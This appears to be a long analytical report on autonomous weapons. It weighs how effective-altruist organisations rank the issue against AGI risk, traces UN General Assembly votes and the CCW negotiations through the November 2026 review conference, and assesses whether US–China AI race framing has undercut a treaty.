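In 2026, Founders Pledge's head of research, Matt Lerner, wrote in *What happens when war gets automated?* that the danger had come closer. One forecast cited in the original report, that someone would carry out an autonomous assassination by 2025, had not come true. Lerner still prefers the same approach, which is unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts and research on controlling nuclear escalation. He is proud that Founders Pledge funded such talks before Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. The talks may have contributed to the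 statement, but the timing doesn't show that they did.

Opinions on the effective altruists' forum are more varied. One contributor argued in 2019 that autonomous weapons would probably do more good than harm, so campaigning against them wasn't worthwhile. Others have said that avoiding an arms race in these weapons would be practice for avoiding one in AGI.

Some organisations outside this debate treat military AI as a major risk in its own right. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) lists it among the greatest threats to humanity and calls AI in nuclear command systems the most serious long-term danger. The Center for AI Policy, an American AI safety group, warned in its *Report on Autonomous Weapons and AI Policy* (2024) that autonomous weapons had probably already killed someone.

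### What donors have paid for

Nobody seems to have published a reliable total for spending on autonomous weapons work, so only a rough comparison with AI safety is possible. AI safety was once a very small field too, with funding that Wiblin put at $10 million a year in an early profile for 80,000 Hours. Coefficient Giving gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and in early 2025 it expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research within five months. It has a grant programme for the risks of advanced AI but none for autonomous weapons.

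FLI gave about $7 million to AI safety researchers in 2015. It does much of its autonomous weapons work itself, so its grants are a poor guide to what it spends on that work. Founders Pledge paid for the US–China talks from its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, but Lerner doesn't give the amount.

Estimates of staff numbers are a little better. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a 2022 profile, estimated that about 300 people worked directly on the problem. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* now puts the number working on AI alignment and control at around 1,000. The profile on great power conflict guesses very roughly that 13,000 people in the American government, think tanks and universities work on the most relevant parts of preventing such a war. Few of them specialise in autonomous weapons.

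### How crowded the field is

Whether autonomous weapons count as neglected depends on how one defines the problem. The campaign for a treaty has hundreds of member organisations, and governments have discussed the weapons at the UN for years. Far fewer people study how these weapons could set off a nuclear crisis. 80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score better, and that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it.

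*Against neglectedness*, another forum post, argues that the method gives too much weight to how few people work on a problem. The method assumes that extra money usually does less good as a field grows, because people take the best opportunities first. But a treaty campaign may achieve almost nothing until enough governments agree to negotiate, so the last few supporters could matter more than the first hundred. 80,000 Hours accepts that increasing returns can happen but thinks they are rare.

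### Escalation, cheap killing and precedent

People who want autonomous weapons ranked higher worry most about escalation. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, fears a "flash war", in which machines on both sides react to each other faster than people can intervene. He compares it to a flash crash, in which trading programs drive share prices down sharply within minutes.

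Scharre illustrates the value of human judgement with a 1983 incident in which a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, knew the system was new and thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, so he reported a malfunction. A machine that relied on its sensors might have reported an attack. The incident is a good argument for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, but it is less clear that banning small drones that hunt soldiers would make a nuclear crisis less likely.

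The argument about cheap killing fits small drones better. The original Founders Pledge report cited an estimate by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of FLI, that AI could bring the cost of killing a person in war below $400. Lerner writes that Ukrainian drones can now do it for about $1,000. At that price, killing 100,000 people would cost $100 million, which many governments and some criminal organisations could afford. But people still pilot most of Ukraine's drones, so the $1,000 figure is evidence that drones are cheap, not that autonomy has made killing cheaper. Autonomy would remove a different limit, the need for thousands of trained pilots willing to take part in a massacre.

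Lerner cites a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus of a 75% chance that autonomous weapons will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. Someone can accept this forecast and still rank AGI first, because the method multiplies a harm's likelihood by its size. A likely massacre of 50 people therefore counts for much less than a small chance of extinction.

The argument from precedent is harder to quantify. A treaty on autonomous weapons could give governments practice in limiting AI and make a later agreement on AGI easier. The practice would be imperfect, because inspectors would have to check different things under an AGI agreement. A treaty that the great powers ignored could even persuade people that limits on AI don't work.

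### Scharre's alternatives to a ban

In October 2025, Scharre told 80,000 Hours that he understood the sentiment behind a global ban on autonomous weapons but thought a ban was "just not realistic". He said none of the major military powers supported one. He thinks campaigners are relying on a model from the 1990s, when the end of the Cold War made it easier to ban landmines. Since Russia invaded Ukraine, anyone who asks Ukrainians to give up a useful weapon needs a very strong case.

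Scharre is more hopeful about a ban on autonomous weapons that target people rather than tanks, ships or radars. Armies would lose less by accepting it, because people move slowly enough for a human operator to keep up. A soldier can also escape a weapon that targets tanks by climbing out and running away, but "you can't stop being a person." Such a ban is close to the part of Stop Killer Robots' proposal that governments left out of their draft. Scharre admits that jamming in Ukraine gives armies a reason to want these weapons.

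He also suggests an agreement on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near each other in peacetime, modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement. Within each army, he wants what he calls human circuit breakers. For example, a swarm of drones could stop after a set number of attacks and wait for an officer's order to continue. The software might still make terrible mistakes, but the circuit breaker would limit the damage before a person had to decide. Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, calls bans unlikely but circuit breakers vital in her summary.

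Scharre points out that no one can halt a war the way a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone at once. Each army would have to build circuit breakers into its own weapons, and a commander who expected the enemy's drones to keep attacking would be tempted to switch the circuit breakers off. Circuit breakers are therefore more promising for preventing accidents in peacetime or in a crisis than for limiting a war. They also overlap with the limits on time and place that Stop Killer Robots wants.

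### Wrongs that don't add up

Many disarmament campaigners would object to the ranking itself. One complaint is that it lets possible future deaths outweigh the harm military AI is doing to people now. AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* accuses the AI safety field of staying silent about military AI, whose risks it calls "very real and present".

Another complaint is that some wrongs are no less serious for being rare. When the Future of Life Institute published its 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, it quoted Toby Walsh, one of the organisers, as saying that people must not let machines decide who lives and who dies. On this view, a machine that kills one person without human judgement wrongs that person, however many others it kills.

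80,000 Hours replies that people who refuse to compare problems still favour some over others, but without much thought. Its method also lets users define scale by their own values. A campaigner could count a killing by a machine as worse than an ordinary death, but would have to count it as 80 times worse to close the gap in the example above.

The method also allows people to do the work they are best at. 80,000 Hours thinks a person may have 100 times the impact in a job that suits them better. A lawyer with twenty years of experience in weapons treaties could therefore accept that AGI is the more pressing problem and still do more good by working on autonomous weapons.

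This is a good answer for someone choosing a career or a charity, but not for someone who thinks that building a machine to kill people is forbidden, not just harmful. A moral rule of that kind limits what an engineer may build without determining how much donors should spend on stopping others. A person could therefore accept both ways of thinking, giving every spare dollar to AGI safety and still refusing to work on weapons.

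### Whether the ranking explains the military partnerships

For the same reason, giving autonomous weapons a low ranking can't justify supplying an army. Donating to malaria prevention instead of fraud prevention doesn't make it acceptable to help a fraudster. At most, the ranking could explain why many people in AI safety put little effort into opposing the military contracts.

Even that explanation has problems. Tegmark thinks AGI could kill everyone, yet he campaigns against autonomous weapons. 80,000 Hours came to see great power conflict as more pressing in the same years that AI companies signed their Pentagon contracts. The companies that defended military work mostly said democracies needed the best AI, not that autonomous weapons were a minor problem.

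A common cause fits the evidence better. People who expect AGI soon have a reason to rank autonomous weapons low, because they think AGI will be much worse. If they also fear that a dictatorship might build AGI first, they have a separate reason to want democratic armies to have the best AI. Tegmark also fears AGI but opposes racing, which helps explain why he reaches a different conclusion.

The method may still have an indirect effect, because it encourages people to go where they can influence decisions. The profile on great power conflict recommends careers in government and at think tanks that advise it, and Ruhl tells donors to focus on the countries most likely to build the weapons. People who follow this advice will often work with defence officials and may find it hard to criticise them.

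A reader of the 2023 summary of *Great power conflict* similarly complained that 80,000 Hours' job board listed CSIS and RAND, think tanks the reader considered too interventionist or too close to arms manufacturers. The reader wanted the board to include the Quincy Institute, which argues for military restraint. The profile's author replied that Quincy was controversial and could be dogmatic, and that he found it hard to tell whether its work did good or harm.

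## How governments have voted and negotiated on autonomous weapons

Scharre's main objection to a global ban on autonomous weapons was that no major military power supported one. The diplomatic record mostly supports this claim. More than 150 countries have backed a UN resolution on the weapons every year since 2023, and Russia has voted against it every time. The United States supported the first two resolutions and opposed the next two. China says it favours a ban, but on a kind of weapon that hardly any army would want. In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to spend two years developing "an instrument", without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

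### How the CCW decides

Governments adopted the CCW in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. The convention mostly sets out procedures, while its five protocols restrict specific weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A country that joins must accept at least two protocols of its choice. A treaty on autonomous weapons could become the sixth protocol.

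The CCW's 128 members meet every year and hold a larger review conference every five years. They began informal talks on autonomous weapons in 2014, and since 2017 a group of governmental experts has done the detailed work. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the members asked this group in November 2023 for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This mandate allowed the experts to draft material for a treaty but not to negotiate one.

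CCW meetings decide by consensus, so a text passes without a vote if nobody objects. A campaigner's account of the talks, OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다* (2026), quotes Chile's delegate as saying that consensus means building common ground and is not the same as unanimity. But in practice, 127 members can't overrule one that objects. A government rarely has to reject a whole text, because the others will usually weaken the wording to get its agreement.

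Article 8 of the convention lets a majority start negotiations without consensus. According to Stop Killer Robots, any member can send a written proposal for a new protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who asks all members for their views. If at least 65 of the 128 members agree, the Secretary-General convenes a negotiating conference that any country may attend, including non-members.

Supporters of a treaty may already have enough votes to start negotiations. Human Rights Watch reported that, by September 2026, 76 countries wanted to move to negotiations, including 70 CCW members. But some of the 70 might not be willing to start them over American and Russian objections. A negotiating conference could also fail at the end, because Article 8 requires governments to adopt a new protocol in the same way as the convention. They adopted the convention by consensus, so an opponent that attended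 could claim a veto.

Supporters could avoid that problem by negotiating outside the CCW, as governments did on landmines, or through the General Assembly, which launched the talks on the nuclear weapons ban.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly's First Committee deals with disarmament, and every UN member can vote in it. Its resolutions aren't binding, but no single country can block them.

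| Date | For | Against | Abstaining | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Russia, the United States and three others |
| 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United States |

The totals for the first three years come from Stop Killer Robots' reports, *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The 2026 totals come from Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The full General Assembly votes again on each resolution a few weeks later, so some sources give different numbers.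 Human Rights Watch (2024), for example, reports 166 in favour, 3 against and 15 abstaining in the December 2024 vote.

Support has stayed between 91% and 93% of the countries that voted or abstained. The drop to 156 votes in favor in 2025 mostly reflects lower participation, since eight fewer countries took part than in 2024.

The most important change came from the United States, which voted for the resolution in 2023 and 2024 but against it in 2025, the first vote of President Trump's second term. Israel abstained in 2023 but voted against in 2026. India opposed the first resolution but was not among the opponents in 2024 or 2026. China abstained in 2023 and 2026.

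The four resolutions called for different things. The first, in 2023, requested a report from the Secretary-General. The second set up talks in New York open to every country, and 96 attended in May 2025. The third called on the CCW to finish its draft "with a view to future negotiation", which Stop Killer Robots considered a modest request, and did not provide for more talks in New York. The fourth, in 2026, called for negotiations. A government could therefore vote for the 2023 text while opposing a treaty, as the United States did at the time, but a vote for the 2026 text committed it to supporting negotiations.

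### What the United States, China and Russia have said

The United States has changed its position on binding rules less than its votes. In 2018 it gave the CCW's experts a paper on the "humanitarian benefits" of the technology, arguing that more precise weapons could spare civilians. In 2021, under President Biden, it rejected a treaty and proposed a "non-binding code of conduct". In 2023 it launched a non-binding political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 countries have endorsed.

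The Trump administration also argues that existing law is enough. Before the 2026 review conference, it proposed a five-year mandate for talks on a non-binding agreement, according to Cyprus Mail's *US and Russia resist binding rules on AI weapons* (2026). WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio warned in a speech that weekend against "quoting laws to men with swords". He wasn't talking specifically about autonomous weapons.

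China sounded much more favourable in April 2018, when it told the expert group that it wanted a short protocol to ban the use of "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". It did not propose to ban their development. In a working paper the same month, it listed five characteristics of the weapons it had in mind:

- They are lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point while they carry out their task.
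- They have what the paper calls "impossibility for termination", so nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill and injure indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets.
- They learn from their surroundings and develop abilities beyond what people expected.

A ban on weapons with all five of the characteristics China describes would have almost no effect. It wouldn't cover a quadcopter that hunts people by a stored description if the operator could call it back or if its software never changed after launch. Commanders would have little use for a weapon that did meet China's description, since it might attack their own troops and they couldn't switch it off.

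In 2022 China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which have much the same five characteristics, and "acceptable" ones, which may be highly autonomous but remain under human control. This resembles the campaigners' plan to ban some weapons and regulate others, but China would ban far fewer. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that China is deliberately ambiguous. China says it will support a binding instrument once conditions are ripe.

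Russia has been the most consistent opponent. In 2017 it told the expert group that a "lack of working samples" was the main problem in discussing autonomous weapons, and it argued against banning a class of weapons that people barely understood. It has also argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. The claim about working samples is harder to make now that Ukrainian military intelligence has reported finding a Russian drone that can select its own targets. However, IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* cites experts who see no evidence yet that anyone is using fully autonomous lethal weapons. Russia did not announce a position before the 2026 conference.

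### The expert group's last session

The group of experts had 30 hours of meetings left when its final session opened on 31 August 2026. Much of the argument was over phrases that seem interchangeable. The Red Cross and countries including Pakistan, Brazil, Austria and Norway wanted the text to say "group of specific targets", meaning targets someone had identified beforehand. The final version says "specific group of targets". According to OhmyNews, Pakistan feared that a description, such as people in uniform carrying weapons, could count as a specific group, and that a machine choosing victims from that group would then fall outside the definition. Such a machine might also shoot a farmer in a khaki shirt carrying a long tool.

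Governments also disagreed over whether to write "human judgment and control" or "control and human judgment". Egypt objected that with control first, an army might claim to comply merely by fitting a safety device to the machine. China joined Ireland, Norway, Pakistan and Brazil in wanting judgment first. The United States wanted control first, with support from Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea, and got its way. But Ireland and Norway secured a sentence saying that, however an army exercises control, people must decide what the law requires and act on it. For example, a commander might have to limit where and for how long a drone can operate.

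On the last scheduled day, Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) reported that diplomats were unsure whether they would reach any agreement. The members continued talks in private until about three the next morning. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreed text as a first step towards possible treaty talks.

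The text describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is and restricts systems that can't comply with the law. It also states that compliance requires human control and judgment. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States were among the countries that insisted on weakening the text. The final version no longer mentions ethics, the design and development of the weapons, or whether they are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also covers only humanitarian law, which applies in armed conflict, whereas earlier drafts covered international law as a whole. Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

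### The Seventh Review Conference

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with several proposals on the table. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to begin negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Campaigners asked for a binding protocol within a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The Swiss ambassador presiding over the conference proposed two years. Britain, France and Germany suggested negotiating an instrument and leaving its legal status open, while the United States wanted five years for something non-binding.

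The number of countries in favour depends on the question. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports a count by Stop Killer Robots of 130 countries that support a binding instrument. That is far more than the 76 that had said they were ready to start negotiations. WGCU includes France and Germany among at least 50 countries calling for a strict timetable for binding rules, which fits poorly with the two countries' joint proposal with Britain.

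On the first day, Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other country supported the demand, according to IBTimes UK. Excélsior reports that Russia wanted to keep the European Union, an observer, from denouncing the war in Ukraine.

Most of the remaining argument was about how far to weaken the president's proposal. In Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the changes went as follows:

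| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
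| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The members adopted the last version that morning. Under the two-year mandate, an expert group will develop the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The conference president said the work would clarify which weapons humanitarian law allows governments to prohibit and which they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

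### Who blocked the stronger mandate

Accounts differ on how to divide responsibility for the weak result between Russia and the United States. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, says activists accused both countries of blocking stronger language but blamed obstruction during the week largely on Russia. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from both. Løvold blames both in his headline, but the specific objections he describes in the final hours came from Russia, which objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of Russia's delegation reportedly said Moscow had not authorised him to accept negotiations of any kind.

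Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and his account relies partly on what delegates told him because the last meetings were closed. It is still the most detailed account available, and it agrees with the other reports that Russia did most of the visible blocking. The United States might also have rejected the 2:00 text. Its proposal for five years of non-binding talks was further from that text than the final mandate is, and once Russia had objected, no other opponent needed to.

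### Official reactions

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, and the conference president both called the mandate a "significant achievement". Nakamitsu acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted governments to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but said in Anews that the possibility of one was "still open; it's not closed". She also regretted that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how well members follow the CCW's existing rules. In Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026), she called this especially unfortunate at a time of growing conflict.

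The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate and told governments to find a way to act on the October resolution. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said technology was "moving faster than diplomacy". Tegmark and Stop Killer Robots condemned the delay, and Løvold concluded that governments serious about a treaty would have to pursue it outside the CCW. If they keep working within the CCW, its experts can recommend a binding protocol by 2028, but any member can block it.

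## Whether race framing undercuts a ban on autonomous weapons

Russia did most of the visible blocking in Geneva in November 2026, and it had no reason to protect an American lead over China. Framing AI as a US–China race therefore explains at most part of why there is no treaty on autonomous weapons. The framing may matter more to whether the United States would ever join one. American officials have cited rivalry with China to justify launching a drone programme, and a race to justify loosening the Pentagon's own rules. There is little evidence so far that either argument is why American diplomats reject a treaty.

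### Four ways race framing could work against a ban

Each of these takes several steps, and each has a step that is easier to doubt than the others.

- It could justify weapons programmes. Officials say the United States must keep up with China, Congress pays for autonomous weapons, commanders build their plans around them, and the government then refuses to give them up. The doubtful step is the first one, because the Pentagon might have wanted the same weapons without any talk of a race.
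- It could make restraint look like surrender. If one side has to win, any limit on American weapons seems to help China, so officials reject limits. But a treaty could limit China too, so this only follows if they expect China to cheat or stay out.
- It could destroy the trust that a treaty needs. Beijing hears that Washington is determined to win and stops believing American promises, and neither government accepts a limit that it can't check. The difficulty is showing that American words changed Chinese policy, since Beijing can also see what the United States builds.
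- It could draw AI experts away from the ban. People who once signed letters against autonomous weapons decide that democracies need the best military AI, so they stop campaigning and the treaty loses support. The last step is the least certain, because the major military powers mostly ignored the experts' letters anyway.

### Replicator

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous systems within two years. She presented it as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. The United States would counter them "with mass of our own", according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*. The Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023) attributes the programme's urgency to competition with China. At a U.S.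 House subcommittee hearing that October, the chairman, Mike Gallagher, also described Replicator as a way to combat China's "sheer mass".

In *Move Fast and Scale*, Hicks and her former speechwriter, Aaron Sherman, give a more complicated account of the drone program's origins. They write that the Chinese military's rapid progress made the problem urgent, but that they wanted to fix the Pentagon's slow purchasing. In June 2023 an adviser suggested that the department's leaders back one big project that would force wider change. The team named it the "Trojan Horse" before deciding what the project would be. Hicks chose drones partly because the armed services had resisted them for decades.

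Hicks and Sherman say they announced the plan so publicly to deter China and because they thought a "call-to-arms" was vital to get industry, Congress and the Pentagon's bureaucracy to act. They kept the announcement secret beforehand so that nobody could weaken it. Their account is good evidence that talk of China can help officials push an autonomous systems programme past reluctant colleagues.

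But the contest Hicks described was with China's fleet and missiles, not a race in AI, and those forces would have worried the Pentagon even if nobody had mentioned AGI. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) reports that officials also drew on the example of Ukraine, which by some estimates was using up to 10,000 cheap drones and similar systems a month. Hicks made the same connection in a London speech, according to Air University's *Hicks Discusses Future Character of Warfare in London Keynote Address*.

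Replicator also did little to make the United States dependent on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems by its August 2025 deadline, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the exact number is classified. The systems it chose included the Switchblade 600, an attack drone whose operator can call off a strike, and the Ghost-X, a reconnaissance drone. Stop Killer Robots' proposed treaty would allow both as long as a person chose the targets. Later purchases came closer to what campaigners fear, because the Pentagon also wanted software that would let groups of drones attack together. The Pentagon's 2027 request for drones and autonomy would give the United States a much larger stake in these weapons if Congress approves it.

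Nine weeks after Hicks launched Replicator, the United States voted for the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons. The resolution only asked for a report, so the vote committed the United States to little. But it shows that a government can cite China to justify buying drones and still support talks about limiting them.

### The January 2026 AI strategy

Hegseth's strategy memo of 9 January 2026 is much closer to the AI companies' race framing. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, uses the word "race" five times in the six-page document, once in the phrase "AI arms race", and refers to adversaries without naming China. In the official announcement, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, the department promised to make the United States "the world's undisputed AI-enabled fighting force".

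Hegseth reasons that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, that speed therefore wins, and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't estimate either risk. He tells officials to weigh such trade-offs "as if we were at war", and he wants suppliers' newest models in military use within 30 days of their public release. One of his seven priority projects would develop AI agents to help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.)

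He also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board could presumably waive the senior review that most autonomous weapons need, because that review is Pentagon policy rather than law.

Hegseth's memo is the best direct evidence that race framing weakens restraint, because he gives the race as his reason for accepting more risk. But he might have wanted the same changes anyway. Where the memo demands AI without limits on lawful military uses, he attacks "utopian idealism" and "social ideology", which have nothing to do with China. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counts this as the Pentagon's third AI-acceleration strategy in four years, so the desire for speed also predates him.

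Hegseth's memo concerns American rules and doesn't discuss treaties. Someone who believes that speed wins could still prefer a treaty that slowed both sides down.

### What American diplomats say in Geneva

American diplomats have given different reasons for opposing a treaty. At the CCW's review conference in December 2021, the delegation said that its proposed code of conduct would help clarify what international law requires and promote responsible behaviour, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Haber24's *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu*, which draws on Reuters, adds that the United States cited benefits of the weapons such as precision. The United States had made the same arguments in its 2018 paper on humanitarian benefits, and none of them depends on China.

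China appears as a partner in accounts of the November 2026 conference. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's reporting, says the United States told others that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week. Diplomats said the American delegates were seeking consensus, while Russia was deliberately obstructing the talks.

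Still, press reports quote only a few sentences from meetings that last for days, and diplomats have good reason not to say they oppose a treaty because of China when the Chinese delegation is in the room. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that race framing plays no part. But it means that anyone who blames race framing for the American position has to infer its influence from what officials say in Washington.

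### Whether American opposition came first

If the United States opposed a treaty before anyone talked about an AI race, the talk can't have caused its opposition, but the record doesn't clearly show which came first. The United States, Russia, South Korea, Israel and Australia blocked progress towards a treaty in August 2018, according to *'Killer robots' ban blocked by US and Russia at UN meeting* (Busby and Cuthbertson, 2018). That was about a year after China published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and American companies began to warn of a race.

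The Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, from November 2012, already allowed it to develop them, subject to review. In 2014 it began the Third Offset Strategy, which relied partly on autonomy to preserve an American military advantage over China and Russia. So an older, military rivalry with China was shaping American plans before the idea of an AI race became popular.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* suggests another reason for the refusal in 2018. It describes American resistance as "instinctive hostility" to any international measure that might limit the country's freedom of action. The United States rejected even a nonbinding political declaration at that meeting.

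Later changes fit this explanation better than they fit race framing. Under Biden, Washington often talked about competing with China, restricted chip exports and launched Replicator, but it also issued its own political declaration on military AI and voted for two UN resolutions on autonomous weapons. It began voting against such resolutions after Trump returned to office. His administration talks even more about an AI race, but it is also more hostile to international agreements, so the change in votes doesn't show which of the two mattered.

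### Countries outside the US–China race

Russia, India and Israel have all resisted a treaty at some point, though none of them would be competing in a race between the United States and China. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) held these three and the United States mainly responsible for preventing negotiations in 2021.

Russia is the most important of the three. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks Move on Killer Robots Ban* attributed the failure of the CCW's November 2018 meeting mainly to Russian opposition, and other reports gave much the same account eight years later. Stern describes a traditional Russian reluctance to accept constraints in advance. Russia also has its own race framing, since Vladimir Putin said in September 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. But that framing didn't come from Americans who want to beat China, and they couldn't end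 Russian opposition by changing how they talk.

Israel was making autonomous weapons long before the United States and China began racing on AI. Its Harpy drone, from around 1990, circles an area until it detects an enemy radar and dives into it. Israel sold some to China in the 1990s. Israel still opposed binding rules in November 2026, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). India's reasons are harder to establish, but its long-running border disputes with Pakistan and China would give it a motive even if the United States were not racing China.

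Other military powers were reluctant too. Antena 3 lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, though IBTimes UK puts France and Germany on the opposite side. China, supposedly in the race, supported a new protocol or was open to one, though it would ban only weapons that hardly any army wants.

This comparison is strong evidence that race framing is not the main reason the CCW has not produced a treaty. Under the consensus rule, Russia could have blocked one by itself, whatever the United States said about China.

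### Rivals who agreed on limits

Rival countries can agree to limit weapons during an arms race. In the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy warned that the United States was on the wrong side of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, but it turned out that the United States had more missiles. In August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, his government signed a treaty with the Soviet Union and Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The superpowers first agreed to limit missiles in 1972, while both were still building more advanced ones.

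These examples are less encouraging about trust. Governments could detect atmospheric tests from far away and count missile silos by satellite, so neither side had to rely on the other's word. The Biological Weapons Convention, also concluded in 1972, had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge germ weapons programme after joining it. Even if Washington and Beijing never mentioned a race, a ban on autonomous weapons would have a similar problem, because inspectors can't easily check software.

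### Other explanations

The simplest explanation for the lack of a treaty is that countries with advanced weapons want to keep an advantage over whoever they might fight. This explains the positions of Russia, Israel, India and the United States. In practice, this motive is hard to distinguish from a belief in an AI race, since an official who wants better weapons than China's and one who believes in a race will usually oppose the same treaty. But they should differ about testing, because an army that only wants an advantage has good reason to avoid weapons that don't work, while one that believes speed decides everything may accept more failures. Hegseth's memo fits the belief in a race, but the American position in Geneva fits either motive.

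The war in Ukraine has probably made existing opponents of a new protocol firmer rather than created new ones. Russia and the United States were already blocking talks in 2018, four years before the full-scale invasion. Antena 3 reports that Ukraine itself supported a protocol or was open to one, although it has a stronger military need for these weapons than almost anyone. It is also unclear how often armies have used them. Swissinfo reported shortly before the conference that the UN and the Red Cross could not confirm a single case. Activists say there have been a few, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information often doesn't reveal how much a person was involved in a given attack.

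Disputes over definitions explain the lack of negotiations less well since September 2026, when the CCW's experts agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted that description among the positive parts of the experts' report. If definitions had been the main obstacle, the agreement should have made negotiations much easier to start. But the United States still asked for five years of talks on something non-binding, and Russia wouldn't accept the word "negotiate".

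The consensus rule lets a few countries block a treaty, but it doesn't explain why they want to or why supporters keep negotiating under it. In December 2021 Stop Killer Robots called the CCW a dead end, and Human Rights Watch proposed an independent process like the one for landmines. Five years later the governments that want a treaty are still negotiating in the CCW, probably because they think a treaty without the main producers of autonomous weapons would achieve little. If so, American attitudes matter even though Russia does most of the blocking, because supporters might be more willing to proceed without Russia if the United States would join them.

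### How convincing the four arguments are

The grades below concern American policy, since none of the four explains Russia's.

| Effect of race framing | Judgement | What would strengthen it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justifies weapons programmes | Moderate. Rivalry with China helped launch Replicator, but the Pentagon had other reasons to buy drones | Testimony that Congress funded autonomous weapons because of a race in AI | Equally fast growth in countries where nobody talks of such a race |
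| Makes restraint look like surrender | Strong for the Pentagon's own rules, moderate for a treaty | Instructions telling American diplomats to reject limits because of China | American acceptance of a binding limit while officials still talk of a race |
| Destroys trust | Weak. China's narrow position on a ban has hardly changed since 2018 | Chinese officials citing American talk of a race when they withdraw an offer | A written US–China agreement on human control of weapons |
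| Draws experts away | Weak. A few prominent people have moved, and many have not | A survey in which signatories of the 2015 letter have changed their minds and give China as the reason | A survey in which most still want a ban |

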